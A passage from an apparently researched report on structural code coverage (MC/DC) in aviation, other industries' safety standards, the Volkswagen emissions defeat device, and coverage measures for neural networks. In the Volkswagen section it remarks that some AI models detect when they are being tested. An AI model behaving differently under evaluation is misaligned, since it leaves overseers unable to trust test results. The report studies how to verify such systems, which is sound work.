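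Gay and colleagues also tried a stricter measure, Observable MC/DC, which requires each condition's effect to reach an output. Tests generated to satisfy it detected 90.5% of mutants on part 1 of the cockpit display, compared with 83.5% for random tests of the same size. However, on the three harder systems, the tool could satisfy only 51% to 76% of the stricter requirements.

The infusion pump systems had ten real faults as well as the mutants. Most were omissions, such as having no way to handle simultaneous requests to start and cancel an infusion. A tool that generates tests from the code cannot derive tests from code that is missing. On the pump manager, 1.8% of the tests generated for MC/DC failed on the faulty version, compared with 27.3% of random tests. These figures are a rough measure because they count failing tests, not separate faults.

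The same experiment suggests how MC/DC helps when developers use it as a check. On the vertical flight guidance system, random tests selected for decision coverage detected 61.7% of mutants, and those selected for MC/DC detected 81.9%. Purely random suites of the same sizes detected 57.3% and 76.6%, so nearly all of MC/DC's 20-point advantage came from having more tests. MC/DC worked mainly as a rule for when to stop testing, which is also the practical reason Romanski gave for it.

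None of these suites was derived from requirements, so the experiment supports aviation's practice only indirectly. DO-178C does not let developers count tests written from the code, but Gay and colleagues expect some developers to use test generators anyway to save money.

### What MC/DC costs

On HETE-2, measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40% of the total testing time. The measurement was quick because Dupuy and Leveson had good tools, so most of that time presumably went into designing the tests.

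Choosing MC/DC over decision coverage added little to the cost. Only 11% of the decisions in the satellite's code had more than one condition, and the two measures are identical for the rest. Chilenski also found a low share in level A avionics code, about 19% of expressions. But the satellite's programmers had kept their decisions simple by nesting one "if" inside another, a style that Dupuy and Leveson consider prone to errors. The mode switch that ignored its delay was an error of this kind.

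Programmers can also reduce the number of tests MC/DC requires by splitting long decisions, as in the smoke alarm example. *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC* (Gay, Rajan and colleagues, 2016) measured how this affects fault finding. It compared two equivalent versions of each of four avionics systems, one with long logical expressions and one with the logic split into short steps. The long version needed between 125% and 1,567% more tests to achieve MC/DC, but those tests detected up to 4,542% more faults. An increase that large means the short version's tests found at most about 2% of the faults in that case.

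Suppose the smoke alarm should sound only when both detectors find smoke, but the programmer types "or" instead of "and". Four tests satisfy MC/DC for each line of the two-line version. Two tests have the system disarmed, with a different detector finding smoke in each. The other two have the system armed, with neither detector finding smoke in one and both finding it in the other. All four tests pass. For the one-line version, MC/DC also requires a test in which only one detector finds smoke while the system is armed, and that test fails.

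The researchers recommend measuring MC/DC on a version of the code with long expressions, even if the aircraft runs a version that splits them into shorter ones. Their tests were all generated from the code. A developer who writes tests from requirements would have the same tests for either version, but measuring coverage on the split version would reveal fewer of the tests' weaknesses.

Tools for measuring MC/DC have become cheaper. Groce, Alipour and Gopinath noted in *Coverage and Its Discontents* (2014) that no widely used development environment could measure it. The free GCC compiler has been able to since version 14, released in 2024. *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (2025) describes the feature, which uses masking MC/DC. With masking MC/DC, a decision with N conditions can need as few as 2√N tests, rounded up, instead of N + 1. A decision with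 36 conditions can need as few as 12 tests instead of 37.

### Coverage in ordinary software

The best-known criticism of coverage comes from outside aviation. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) drew 31,000 random subsets of the developers' tests for five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines, then measured each subset's coverage and the share of mutants it detected. Over subsets of all sizes, coverage and the share of mutants detected rose together, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.95. A correlation of 1 would mean that, of any two subsets, the one with more coverage always detected more mutants.

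The correlation fell when Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only subsets with the same number of tests. For Joda Time, a date library, it dropped from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Stricter coverage measures did no better than statement coverage. They concluded that aviation's MC/DC requirement "may increase expenses without necessarily increasing quality".

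Their data do not really test that requirement. DO-178C requires complete coverage unless the developer can justify a gap, and the subsets rarely came close. Even the developers' full test suites covered only 27% to 91% of statements. Some earlier studies had found that coverage makes a difference only at high levels, and Inozemtseva and Holmes acknowledge that they could have missed such an effect. They also did not measure MC/DC, but a related form of coverage that requires every combination of conditions. Aviation developers use coverage by looking at gaps and asking what is missing, a step the study left out because it chose the subsets at random.

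Holmes later co-wrote a paper that disputes the method, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). It argues that researchers should not hold the number of tests fixed, because developers don't work that way and, in practice, size and coverage grow together. The paper contrasts the 2014 result with a study of 250 Java projects, presented at the same conference, which found a strong correlation between statement coverage and mutant detection. In that study, adding suite size to the statistical model did not improve its predictions.

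Both 2014 studies relied on mutants, which Groce and colleagues consider a doubtful substitute for real faults. Mutation tools spread errors evenly through the code, so a suite that reaches more lines will usually reach more mutants. Real faults may be distributed differently. Groce and colleagues say a convincing study would need many randomly chosen programs, test suites made in many different ways, and a large set of real faults, but no study described here has all three.

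### Tests written by language models

Many developers now have language models write their tests. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) examined 101,123 tests written by 11 models, most of them from 2025. The study used 318 Java methods with real faults, each paired with a repaired version. A test counted as detecting a fault if it passed on the repaired version and failed on the faulty one.

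When the researchers showed the models the repaired code, models whose tests had higher average branch coverage also detected more faults, with a correlation of 0.86. But coverage was a poor guide to which of a single model's test suites were best. The number of tests made little difference, unlike in the 2014 study.

When the researchers showed the models the faulty code, coverage correlated weakly with fault detection in every comparison. This case matters more to a developer who wants to find existing faults. In one example, a method should have treated two pieces of text as equal even if the program stored them in different forms, but the faulty version returned "false", and the model wrote a test that required "false". FAQ 44 warns human testers against the same mistake of taking the expected result from the code.

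*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from 2025, on two collections of programming problems. When the researchers told the model which code its tests had missed, its new tests detected 18.2% of the faults in one collection and 23.5% in the other. The tests triggered about three times as many faults, but many of the tests expected the wrong result. The researchers also told the model which requirements in the original prompt its tests had missed. This led to tests that found 31 and 28 faults that were missed with code coverage guidance, and missed only 4 and 5 that were found with it. Newer models may be better at guessing what a programmer intended, but a model given only the code has no independent statement of what the program should do.

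### The accident record

In 2012, Holloway called the evidence for DO-178B's success "quite strong" because investigators had blamed no fatal airliner crash on a software error. Software had also made flying safer through improved ground proximity warning systems, which had nearly eliminated accidents in which a crew unknowingly flies a working aircraft into the ground.

The claim depends on what counts as a software error. Two people died in the 1993 Warsaw overrun, where the software delayed the spoilers and thrust reversers as its requirements specified. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had made the flight-control function depend on one sensor and assumed that pilots would recognize a malfunction and counter it within seconds. The fault lay largely in Boeing's requirements for the software, which coverage analysis cannot check.

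In 2022, after both crashes, Daniels and Tudor made a narrower claim about only software that failed to implement its requirements correctly. This is the fairer test of coverage analysis, which is meant to check how thoroughly developers tested the implementation. The record on such failures is still very good, but we cannot tell from it how much coverage contributed.

Reviews, tracing, tests, independent checks, the aircraft's backup systems and trained crew might each have prevented an accident. No comparable fleet exists whose developers did everything except measure coverage. The closest comparison is with aircraft approved before DO-178B introduced the MC/DC requirement in 1992, such as the Airbus A320, which relies on software for its flight controls and entered service in 1988. Holloway's statement makes no exception for these aircraft, so the record contains no evidence that they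 did worse.

Fatal accidents are also too rare to show much about whether MC/DC prevents them. Suppose that coding errors would cause one fatal accident per billion flight hours without MC/DC, and one per ten billion with it. An aircraft type that flies 100 million hours would then have a 90% chance of no such accident without MC/DC and a 99% chance with it, so a clean record would be likely either way.

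Manufacturers have better evidence in their own files, which record the gaps that coverage analysis revealed and what engineers found when they investigated them. Dupuy and Leveson observed in 2000 that companies were unwilling to publish details of their testing, and thought the companies had good reason.

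## How other industries combine test results with internal evidence

Developers of industrial controls, cars, trains, spacecraft and medical devices also have to provide evidence about the inside of their software, but few of the rules they follow are as strict about coverage as DO-178C. Regulators of medicines and car crash protection rely much more on outcomes.

### Coverage rules outside aviation

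IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the general standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions, such as shutting down a chemical plant. It grades each function by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4. Each SIL corresponds to a range of target failure rates, whereas a DO-178C software level does not imply one. The 2010 edition of the software part was still current on 13 November 2026, when voting closed on its successor, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026).

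ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Its automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A to D and depend on how badly a failure could hurt someone, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how easily the driver could control it. European railways use EN 50716, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023). According to its Austrian edition, *Bahnanwendungen* (2023), companies could keep using the older railway software standards until 30 October 2026.

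The table compares these three standards with NASA's rule for its own projects. The IEC 61508 entries are based on Parasoft's *Guide to Achieving Functional Safety in Industrial Automation*, and most of the ISO 26262 entries are based on material from Qt. Both companies sell testing tools. Branch coverage requires tests to take every branch in the code both ways.

| Rule | Grades | Statement coverage | Branch coverage | MC/DC |
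|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | SIL 1–4 | Recommended at 1, highly recommended at 2–4 | Recommended at 1–2, highly recommended at 3–4 | Recommended at 1–3, highly recommended at 4 |
| ISO 26262 | ASIL A–D | Highly recommended at A–B, recommended at C–D | Recommended at A, highly recommended at B–D | Recommended at A–C, highly recommended at D |
| EN 50716 | Basic integrity, SIL 1–4 | Recommended at basic, highly recommended at 1–4 | Recommended at 1–2, highly recommended at 3–4 | Not listed |
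| NASA | Safety-critical or not | Included in MC/DC | Included in MC/DC | Required for every safety-critical component |

A developer can leave out a highly recommended technique but has to justify the omission. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) therefore overstates slightly when it says ISO 26262 "requires" MC/DC at ASIL D. The difference may be small in practice. Under the 2023 checklist from CASS, an industry scheme for assessing compliance with IEC 61508, tests must cover all statements from SIL 2, all branches from SIL 3 and all conditions, by MC/DC, at SIL 4. If the tests fall short, the developer must record an appropriate reason. The checklist also lists, as one purpose of testing each module, ensuring that it performs no unintended functions, which are a concern in aviation too.

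IEC 61508 also lets developers justify reusing existing software by its record in service. According to CASS, the developer needs auditable records of how many copies are running, a fault history, and a calculation that compares the record with the failure rate for the SIL. The new use must resemble the old one. If the software has not run for long enough, the developer has to supply a design specification, and review and test all of the code. The developer must also show that any functions the new system does not need are harmless, for example by removing or disabling them.

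The railway standard differs from aviation's in several ways. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, developers who measure coverage component by component should either combine branch coverage with condition or data-flow coverage, or cover every path through the code, which CENELEC calls normally infeasible. Condition coverage in this sense is weaker than MC/DC. Railway engineers may also study the code to choose test inputs that fill gaps left by specification-based tests. Formal proof can excuse developers from measuring coverage under DO-333, but not under the railway standard, where every approved combination of techniques for testing components at SIL 1 to 4 includes code coverage, even the one that uses formal proof.

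EN 50716 lists artificial intelligence and machine learning as "not recommended" in the software architecture at all four safety integrity levels. The draft amendment, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), would clarify this entry without changing the technical requirements, because there are not yet widely accepted standards for verifying such systems in railways.

NASA is the strictest of the four. Its current directive (NASA, 2022) divides software into six classes, but the coverage rule depends only on whether a component is safety-critical. If it is, the tests must achieve 100% MC/DC, and NASA's technical authorities must approve any exception. The directive also limits each safety-critical component to 15 independent paths unless someone in authority waives the limit. Software suppliers must give NASA electronic access to their source code in a form NASA can modify.

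Even so, NASA makes exceptions for software that it buys. Its *Code Coverage for Safety Critical Software* says that a project may be unable to reach full MC/DC for a commercial operating system such as VxWorks. Depending on the risk, the project may then rely on the vendor's certification and the product's history, but it should still test the critical functions thoroughly. NASA's *Multi-condition Software Requirements* warns, as FAQ 43 does, that running code is not enough to test it.

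Medical device software has no comparable coverage threshold. The main international standard, IEC 62304, was published in 2006 and amended in 2015. It classifies software by the worst harm it could contribute to, from no injury (class A) to minor injury (class B) to serious injury or death (class C). Developers must document the software's architecture for classes B and C, and the detailed design of each unit for class C. They set their own criteria for accepting each unit. In 2002 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described the usual coverage measures and advised developers to match the amount of coverage to the risk. It warned that statement coverage alone is not enough to give confidence in a product. In 2023 the FDA advised companies to submit tests of the whole system for all device software, and to add unit tests, integration tests and the design specification for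 riskier products.

All these regimes expect engineers to examine the internals of the more dangerous software. Their agreement is weaker support for the practice than it seems, because ISO 26262 and the railway standards borrowed heavily from IEC 61508 and so are not independent. Their differences also suggest that no particular coverage measure is essential, since the highest railway grade does not require MC/DC.

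### Approval based mainly on outcomes

A company that wants to sell a new drug has to show that it works and is acceptably safe in people, but does not have to know why it works. In the United States, the company has to disclose on the label if the mechanism is unknown, as with lithium, a standard treatment for bipolar disorder.

The strongest evidence that a drug works comes from randomised trials. Researchers randomly assign patients to receive the drug or a comparison treatment, often without telling patients or doctors who is getting which. With enough patients, the two groups will be similar in age, illness and other factors, including ones nobody measured. If the group given the drug does better by more than chance would explain, the drug is the likely cause.

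Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but the patients may still be atypical, because trials usually recruit volunteers and often exclude people who are pregnant or have serious illnesses besides the one being treated. Doctors can still apply the results more widely because human bodies have much in common, each tablet contains nearly the same chemical, and being in a trial does not change how a molecule behaves. Programs have no such regularity, which is why the braking rule could work at 12.345677 metres and fail at 12.345678.

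Trials also have the same statistical limits as software tests, and most are too small to reveal a side effect that harms one patient in 10,000. Regulators therefore accept more risk than aviation does, weigh it against the benefit to patients, and keep collecting reports of side effects after approval. The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) went on sale in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a later trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

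Drug regulators require internal evidence, mostly about the product and how the company makes it. An application describes the drug's chemical structure, impurities, manufacturing process and quality tests, along with animal studies of its toxicity. Inspectors visit the factories. Without these controls, trial results would be weak evidence about the tablets that patients later buy.

In 2007 and 2008, some batches of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, were contaminated with a cheaper substance. The contaminant also slowed clotting, so the batches passed the standard tests of heparin's activity. Doctors noticed the problem when patients had severe reactions, some of them fatal. Chemists then identified the contaminant by analysing its molecular structure, and the official quality standard for heparin soon included structural tests.

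Crash testing relies even more on outcomes. In the US government's rating programme, testers crash a car into a rigid barrier at 35 miles per hour (56 km/h) and measure the forces on the dummies inside, which they can do without the design drawings. The government buys the cars from dealers, so a manufacturer cannot send a specially strengthened one. The results carry over to similar crashes because steel bends in much the same way every time, and a slightly faster crash usually does slightly more damage.

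Crash-test results carry over less well to crashes that differ from the test. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, introduced a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits the barrier. Manufacturers strengthened their cars, some mainly on that side. When the institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, only one would have earned a good rating there too. This happened without any software recognising the test, because the designers knew what the testers would measure and had less reason to improve anything else.

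A car can also change after it passes its crash tests. Takata's airbag inflators worked when new, but heat and humidity slowly degraded their propellant, and some later exploded and killed people. Crash tests on new cars could not reveal this. Investigators found the problem through injuries on the road and explained it by examining the inflators' chemistry. European regulators also require internal evidence about production. A manufacturer must show that it has controls to keep later cars the same as the approved type.

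### The Volkswagen emissions case

Like crash tests, car emissions tests used to measure how a car performed without inspecting its software. Testers ran the car on rollers in a laboratory through a published sequence of speeds while instruments analysed the exhaust. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed, but on the road their engine software reduced the emission controls, and the cars produced far more nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs.

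Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap in 2013, when they tested three diesel cars on American roads with portable instruments for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group. Two of the cars were Volkswagens that had met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, depending on the route.

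The road tests showed that something was wrong but didn't identify the cause. For more than a year after the results came out in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. A recall to update the software did little to help. Regulators then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained software designed to recognise the test.

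In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) analysed the firmware, the program stored in the car's engine controller, to work out how it recognised an official test. The controller tracked how far the car had travelled since the engine started and compared this with the distance a car would have covered by then in an official test. While the two stayed close, the controller kept the emission controls at their test settings. Once the car departed from every known test pattern, the controller could switch to the road settings. The researchers then built a tool to search for similar code and ran it on about 900 firmware images. It found a possible test-recognising function in more than 400, covering eight years of software.

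A different input-output test caught Volkswagen, which is a fair point in favour of testing from the outside. The researchers needed no source code, only a test that the software did not detect. The original test was weak because it was fixed and public. But the road tests could not establish why emissions were high, and road-testing hundreds of software versions would have taken more work than searching them with a program. The search was possible because the road tests and Volkswagen's admission had shown the researchers what to look for. The case is a close precedent for AI evaluation because some AI models also detect when someone is testing them.

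The case also shows that structural coverage analysis, a kind of internal evidence used in aviation, gives outsiders little protection against a dishonest developer, although it helps honest ones find mistakes. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the code on purpose, so they could have written requirements for both modes, tested each one and reported complete coverage. American rules already required carmakers to disclose and justify any feature that reduced emission controls in normal driving, but Volkswagen did not disclose this one.

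Regulators responded by strengthening both kinds of evidence. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency told manufacturers that it would add tests under other driving conditions to look for such software. The European Union made on-road testing part of approval for new car models from September 2017. It also required manufacturers to describe more fully to authorities how their emission controls work and when those controls change.

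## What coverage means for a neural network

Gerard Holzmann, a specialist in software verification, compares two programs that give identical answers. Each takes a code from 1 to 9 and returns a number: 5 for code 1, 3 for code 2, and so on up to 2020 for code 9. Any other code returns 0. One program is a chain of branches:

```
result := 0
if code = 1 then result := 5
elsif code = 2 then result := 3
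...
elsif code = 9 then result := 2020
```

The other looks up the answer in a table:

```
table := (5, 3, ..., 2020)
result := 0
if code >= 1 and code <= 9 then
    result := table[code]
```

They need very different numbers of tests for full coverage.

| Measure | Chain of branches | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 9 tests | 1 test |
| Decision coverage | 10 tests | 2 tests |
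| MC/DC | 10 tests | 3 tests |

Suppose the programmer types 8 instead of 3 as the answer for code 2. In the chain, full statement coverage requires running that line, and a tester who takes the expected result from the requirement will see the error. In the table, testing codes 0, 5 and 10 achieves full MC/DC without reading the faulty entry. The table stores the behaviour as data, which code coverage does not measure. A neural network is an extreme case, with a short program and up to billions of numbers.

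### The rule for parameter data items

DO-178C's rules for parameter data items address part of this problem. If the program reads its nine answers from a separately loaded file, the developer has to verify the file as well as the code. According to the FAA, the high-level requirements should state how the software uses the data, how the file is structured and, where applicable, the value of each element.

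Another informal paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software (2022) explains two objectives for the file. At levels A to D, the developer must show that the file contains every element the requirements define and nothing else, and that each value is correct and consistent with the others. At levels A to C, the developer must also show that verification covered every element. The paper calls this "in some sense, equivalent" to structural coverage of code. One way to show this coverage is to keep a record linking each element to the checks that verified it. A tester who had tried only codes 0, 5 and 10 would then find eight entries with no link.

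Like the data this rule covers, a network's weights determine what a program does. But the rule depends on someone knowing what each value should be, and no requirement specifies a network's 4,071st weight the way one can specify that code 2 gives 3. A developer could copy every trained weight into the requirements, but checking the file against that copy would detect a corrupted file, not a badly trained network.

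Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, rejected this use of the rule because the developer would have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. They consider this practical for small, simple sets of parameters but impossible for large networks. They propose treating the trained network as a set of low-level requirements instead. This works at level D, where DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements. At higher levels, the developer would have to show that the tests cover requirements no human can read.

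### One input runs all the code

A network consists of layers of neurons, which are small calculations. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. In many networks it then passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise, a step called ReLU. Here is the program for one layer:

```
for each neuron
    total := 0
    for each input
        total := total + weight * input
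    if total > 0 then output := total
    else output := 0
```

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives a tiny example network with two inputs, two layers of three neurons each, and an output layer that we can leave out. The table traces the input (0, 1) through the first layer (neurons A, B and C) and the second (D, E and F).

| Neuron | Calculation | Total | Output |
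|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4×0 + 1×1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0×0 − 2×1 | −2 | 0 |
| C | −1×0 + 1×1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 2×1 − 7×0 + 1×1 | 3 | 3 |
| E | 3×1 + 6×0 − 5×1 | −2 | 0 |
| F | −1×1 + 4×0 + 9×1 | 8 | 8 |

This one input runs every line. The "if" is true for A, C, D and F and false for B and E, and both loops repeat and finish. The test therefore achieves statement coverage and decision coverage, and it also achieves MC/DC because each decision has only one condition. If a developer retrained the network for a different task, the program would stay the same, and one input would normally still cover it.

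The test also provides little information about the weights. Six of the 15 weights were multiplied by zero, three because the first input was zero and three because B's output was zero. Those six could have had any values without changing the result.

The same happens in real networks. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of 15 networks, which classified images, steered cars or detected malicious files. Ten inputs were enough to run every line of code in all 15 networks, and for most of them one was enough. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from three aerospace companies, likewise write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case can give 100% coverage.

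### Counting active neurons

Pei and colleagues proposed measuring neurons instead of lines of code. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold t for at least one test. If N is the set of neurons and T the set of tests, then

neuron coverage = |{n in N : output(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|.

With t = 0, the input (0, 1) activates four of the six neurons in the tiny network, so coverage is 67%. The input (0, −1) activates the remaining two, B and E, so the two tests together reach 100%. In the 15 larger networks, ten inputs activated between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons at a threshold of 0.75. Neuron coverage can therefore differ between sets of tests that have the same code coverage.

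It also partly reflects how varied the tests are. In a network that reads handwritten digits, each image activated about 84 neurons on average. Two images of the same digit had an average of 74 activated neurons in common, compared with 46 for images of different digits.

*DeepXplore* also presents a test-generation tool of the same name. The tool needs several networks trained for the same task. A disagreement between them is a sign that at least one is wrong, so nobody has to work out the right answer for every test. The tool starts with an ordinary input and adjusts it step by step to make one network disagree with the others and to activate a neuron that no earlier test had activated. It found thousands of disagreements. In one, a driving network steered left on a bend in the original image but steered right, into the guardrail, when the tool darkened the image slightly.

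The coverage goal contributed less to this success than the search for disagreements. In three trials on the digit networks, adding it raised neuron coverage by little more than one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements found by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues argue that the inputs were more varied, and that many disagreements can come from a single cause. This is fair, but they measured variety by how far the pixels had changed and did not count separate causes.

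Later researchers proposed finer measures. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) credits several to Ma and colleagues. Most start from each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | Divide each neuron's range into k intervals; intervals reached / (k × number of neurons) |
| Boundary coverage | (Neurons pushed above their range + neurons pushed below it) / (2 × number of neurons) |
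| Strong activation coverage | Neurons pushed above their range / number of neurons |
| Top-k coverage | Neurons that were among the k most active in their layer for some test / number of neurons |

Full coverage is not always a sensible goal for these measures. To reach 100% boundary coverage, a tester would have to find inputs that push every neuron's output above its training maximum and others that push it below its training minimum, and the requirements don't call for that.

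### A version of MC/DC for networks

*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage as an adaptation of statement coverage. Sun and colleagues wanted something closer to MC/DC, partly because a few inputs can achieve full neuron coverage. They treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. A neuron's sign is positive if its total is zero or more, and negative otherwise. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ achieve sign-sign coverage for neuron i and a neuron j in the next layer if

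- sign(i, x₁) ≠ sign(i, x₂),
- sign(h, x₁) = sign(h, x₂) for every other neuron h in i's layer, and
- sign(j, x₁) ≠ sign(j, x₂).

They also define value-sign coverage for cases where j changes sign although no neuron in i's layer does. The tester chooses a function g that decides what counts as a significant change in i's value, such as a difference of at least d. The first two conditions then become

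- g(i, x₁, x₂) is true, and
- sign(h, x₁) = sign(h, x₂) for every neuron h in i's layer, including i.

Two further variants look for a change in j's value instead of its sign.

Sign-sign coverage is weaker than the comparison with MC/DC suggests, because the other neurons must keep their signs but not their values. In an example from the paper, the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1) cover the pair A and D in the tiny network. A's total falls from 0.4 to −1, B and C keep their signs, and D's total falls from 0.8 to −14. But B's output rises from 0 to 2, and its weight of −7 accounts for the whole −14. If A had stayed at 0.4, D's total would still have fallen to −13.2, so the pair counts as covered even though B caused D's change of sign.

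The number of pairs is also a problem. Two adjacent layers with 4,096 neurons each have almost 17 million pairs, and each pair needs two suitable inputs. Sun and colleagues let testers group neurons to reduce the work. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) predicted that measures like these would be more likely than others to enter certification because they resemble established ones. Aviation regulators have so far concentrated on other evidence, such as the quality of the training data.

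### What the experiments found

Most early evaluations tested whether coverage was related to adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly to make the network get them wrong. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li and colleagues (2019) found adversarial inputs throughout the finely divided space that these measures define, whereas natural inputs were sparse. They concluded that tools such as DeepXplore probably found errors by searching for them rather than by raising coverage. The three trials on the digit networks fit that explanation.

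In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) modified existing attack methods to also reward higher neuron coverage. Tests with higher coverage found fewer defects, looked less natural and were more biased towards particular answers. Dong and colleagues (2019) compared 100 networks using 25 measures of coverage, robustness and attack success. They found only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness, which is how well a network withstands altered inputs.

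*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) left sign-sign coverage out of its main comparison because it takes too much computation, but tried it in a smaller experiment on an image classifier. The researchers built 200 test sets of 1,000 images each and varied the proportion of adversarial images. Sets with more adversarial images tended to have lower coverage, with a correlation of −0.54. None of the five measures in the main comparison had even a moderate positive correlation either.

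These studies are several years old and mostly concern image networks. *Antidote or Placebo* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven measures on language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. These models are small and old by current standards, but they use the same kinds of layer as newer ones. The researchers treated the outputs of each model's main internal components as neurons and averaged them over all the words in the input.

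The experiment started with 5,000 texts for which the model gave the right answer. Each text was then altered in two ways, once so that the model's answer stayed right and once so that it became wrong. In one example, the model had to judge whether two questions meant the same thing. Misspelling "How" as "Htow" did not change its answer, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" reversed it.

Adding a copy with either harmless or harmful changes to the original texts usually raised coverage by almost the same amount. In models of Llama-2's type, boundary coverage rose by 21.6 percentage points with the harmless changes and by 22.1 with the harmful ones. Across all measures and types of model, the harmful changes added only about 0.3 points more on average. The difference was often statistically significant, but it is far too small for a tester to use to identify which inputs cause errors.

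The measures were better at detecting variety. The researchers compared the original texts with sets made by repeatedly altering a small sample of them. In 26 of 33 cases on classification tasks, the measures ranked the sets in the expected order. In 30 of 33 cases, they also gave higher scores to sets that included more than one category of text. When Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide the generation of new tests, the number of adversarial inputs rose by less than 5%.

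A developer could therefore use these measures to notice that a set of tests is repetitive. But none of these experiments tested whether gaps in coverage can help an engineer find an unintended function, which is the main reason aviation looks for such gaps. Adversarial inputs are a poor substitute for unintended functions because they make a network fail at its intended task. A more relevant experiment would be to plant an unrequested behaviour in a network and see whether gaps in coverage help engineers find it.

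### What a useful measure would need

The braking rule shows why a gap might not appear. Let x be the distance in thousandths of a millimetre, and let r(z) be z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, as in ReLU. A network with five neurons, whose weights an engineer has set by hand, can reproduce the rule together with its leftover exception:

brake = r(50,000,001 − x) − r(50,000,000 − x) − r(x − 12,345,677) + 2r(x − 12,345,678) − r(x − 12,345,679).

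The result is 1 when the brake is on and 0 when it is off. The first two terms apply the brake at 50 metres or less. The last three cancel out at every whole-number reading except 12,345,678, where they subtract 1 and release the brake.

The six tests from the original example all pass, and the test at 25 metres alone activates all five neurons, so neuron coverage is 100%. Using finer intervals helps only a little. If the tester divided each neuron's range into 1,000 intervals and reached every one, the narrowest interval containing the dangerous distance would still be about 5 centimetres wide and contain 50,000 possible readings. A single test in that interval would probably miss the dangerous reading.

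In the original program, the exception had its own line, which didn't run until a test triggered the exception. In the network, the three neurons that produce the exception are active at most distances, but their effects cancel out. Trained networks are even harder to interpret, because one neuron often contributes to many behaviours. Pei and colleagues give the example of a network that mistakes a face with a red nose for a car. One test might activate a neuron for noses and another a neuron for red objects, which would cover both neurons even if no test showed the network a face with a red nose.

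A useful coverage measure would need units that correspond to behaviours, so that any unit the tests missed would point to something the network can do but has not yet done. In the braking network, the right unit is the sum of the last three terms, which is zero in all six tests. An engineer who noticed this could ask when the sum is not zero and which requirement calls for it, the same question they could ask about line 5 of the original program.

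Finding such combinations in a trained network is a task for interpretability research, which some AI developers already use when they audit their models. Coverage, though, requires a complete list of them. A program's source code lists every statement, so a tool can report which ones never ran. With an incomplete list of a network's behaviours, a tester could exercise every item and still miss one that nobody had found.

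## What aviation regulators ask of machine learning

Aviation regulators ask developers for evidence about the training data, the training process and the finished model, rather than a coverage measure for neural networks. The FAA and EASA agree that developers cannot trace requirements to code in the usual way for a learned component, but they disagree about which evidence should count most.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) explains that a designer can normally derive each set of requirements from the one above it and check that the two correspond. With a neural network, training produces the lowest, most detailed level, which may be thousands of weights, and nobody can show which requirement a given weight serves. But programmers can still trace the code that does the network's arithmetic to a description of the network, and test it like any other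 code.

### Learning assurance

EASA calls its approach learning assurance. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote a definition of it as planned actions to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The finished model must also reach a stated level of performance, work on inputs that were not in its training data, and tolerate disturbances. EASA (2026) explains in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that it takes this approach because an assessor can't judge a model's behaviour separately from the data and learning process it depends on.

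Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests. Learning assurance adds a second V, making a W:

1. Developers write requirements for the learned component, including the conditions in which it will operate.
2. They collect and label data, then divide it into sets for training, for comparing candidate models, and for final testing.
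3. They train the model and verify it against its requirements, which completes the first V.
4. They implement the trained model on the aircraft's computer and check that it still has the properties they verified.
5. They test it as part of the whole system.

EASA published detailed objectives in a 2024 concept paper as non-binding guidance for early projects. The table, based on the summary by Bezzecchi and colleagues, lists the objectives and the kind of evidence each calls for.

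| Subject | What the developer must show | Kind of evidence |
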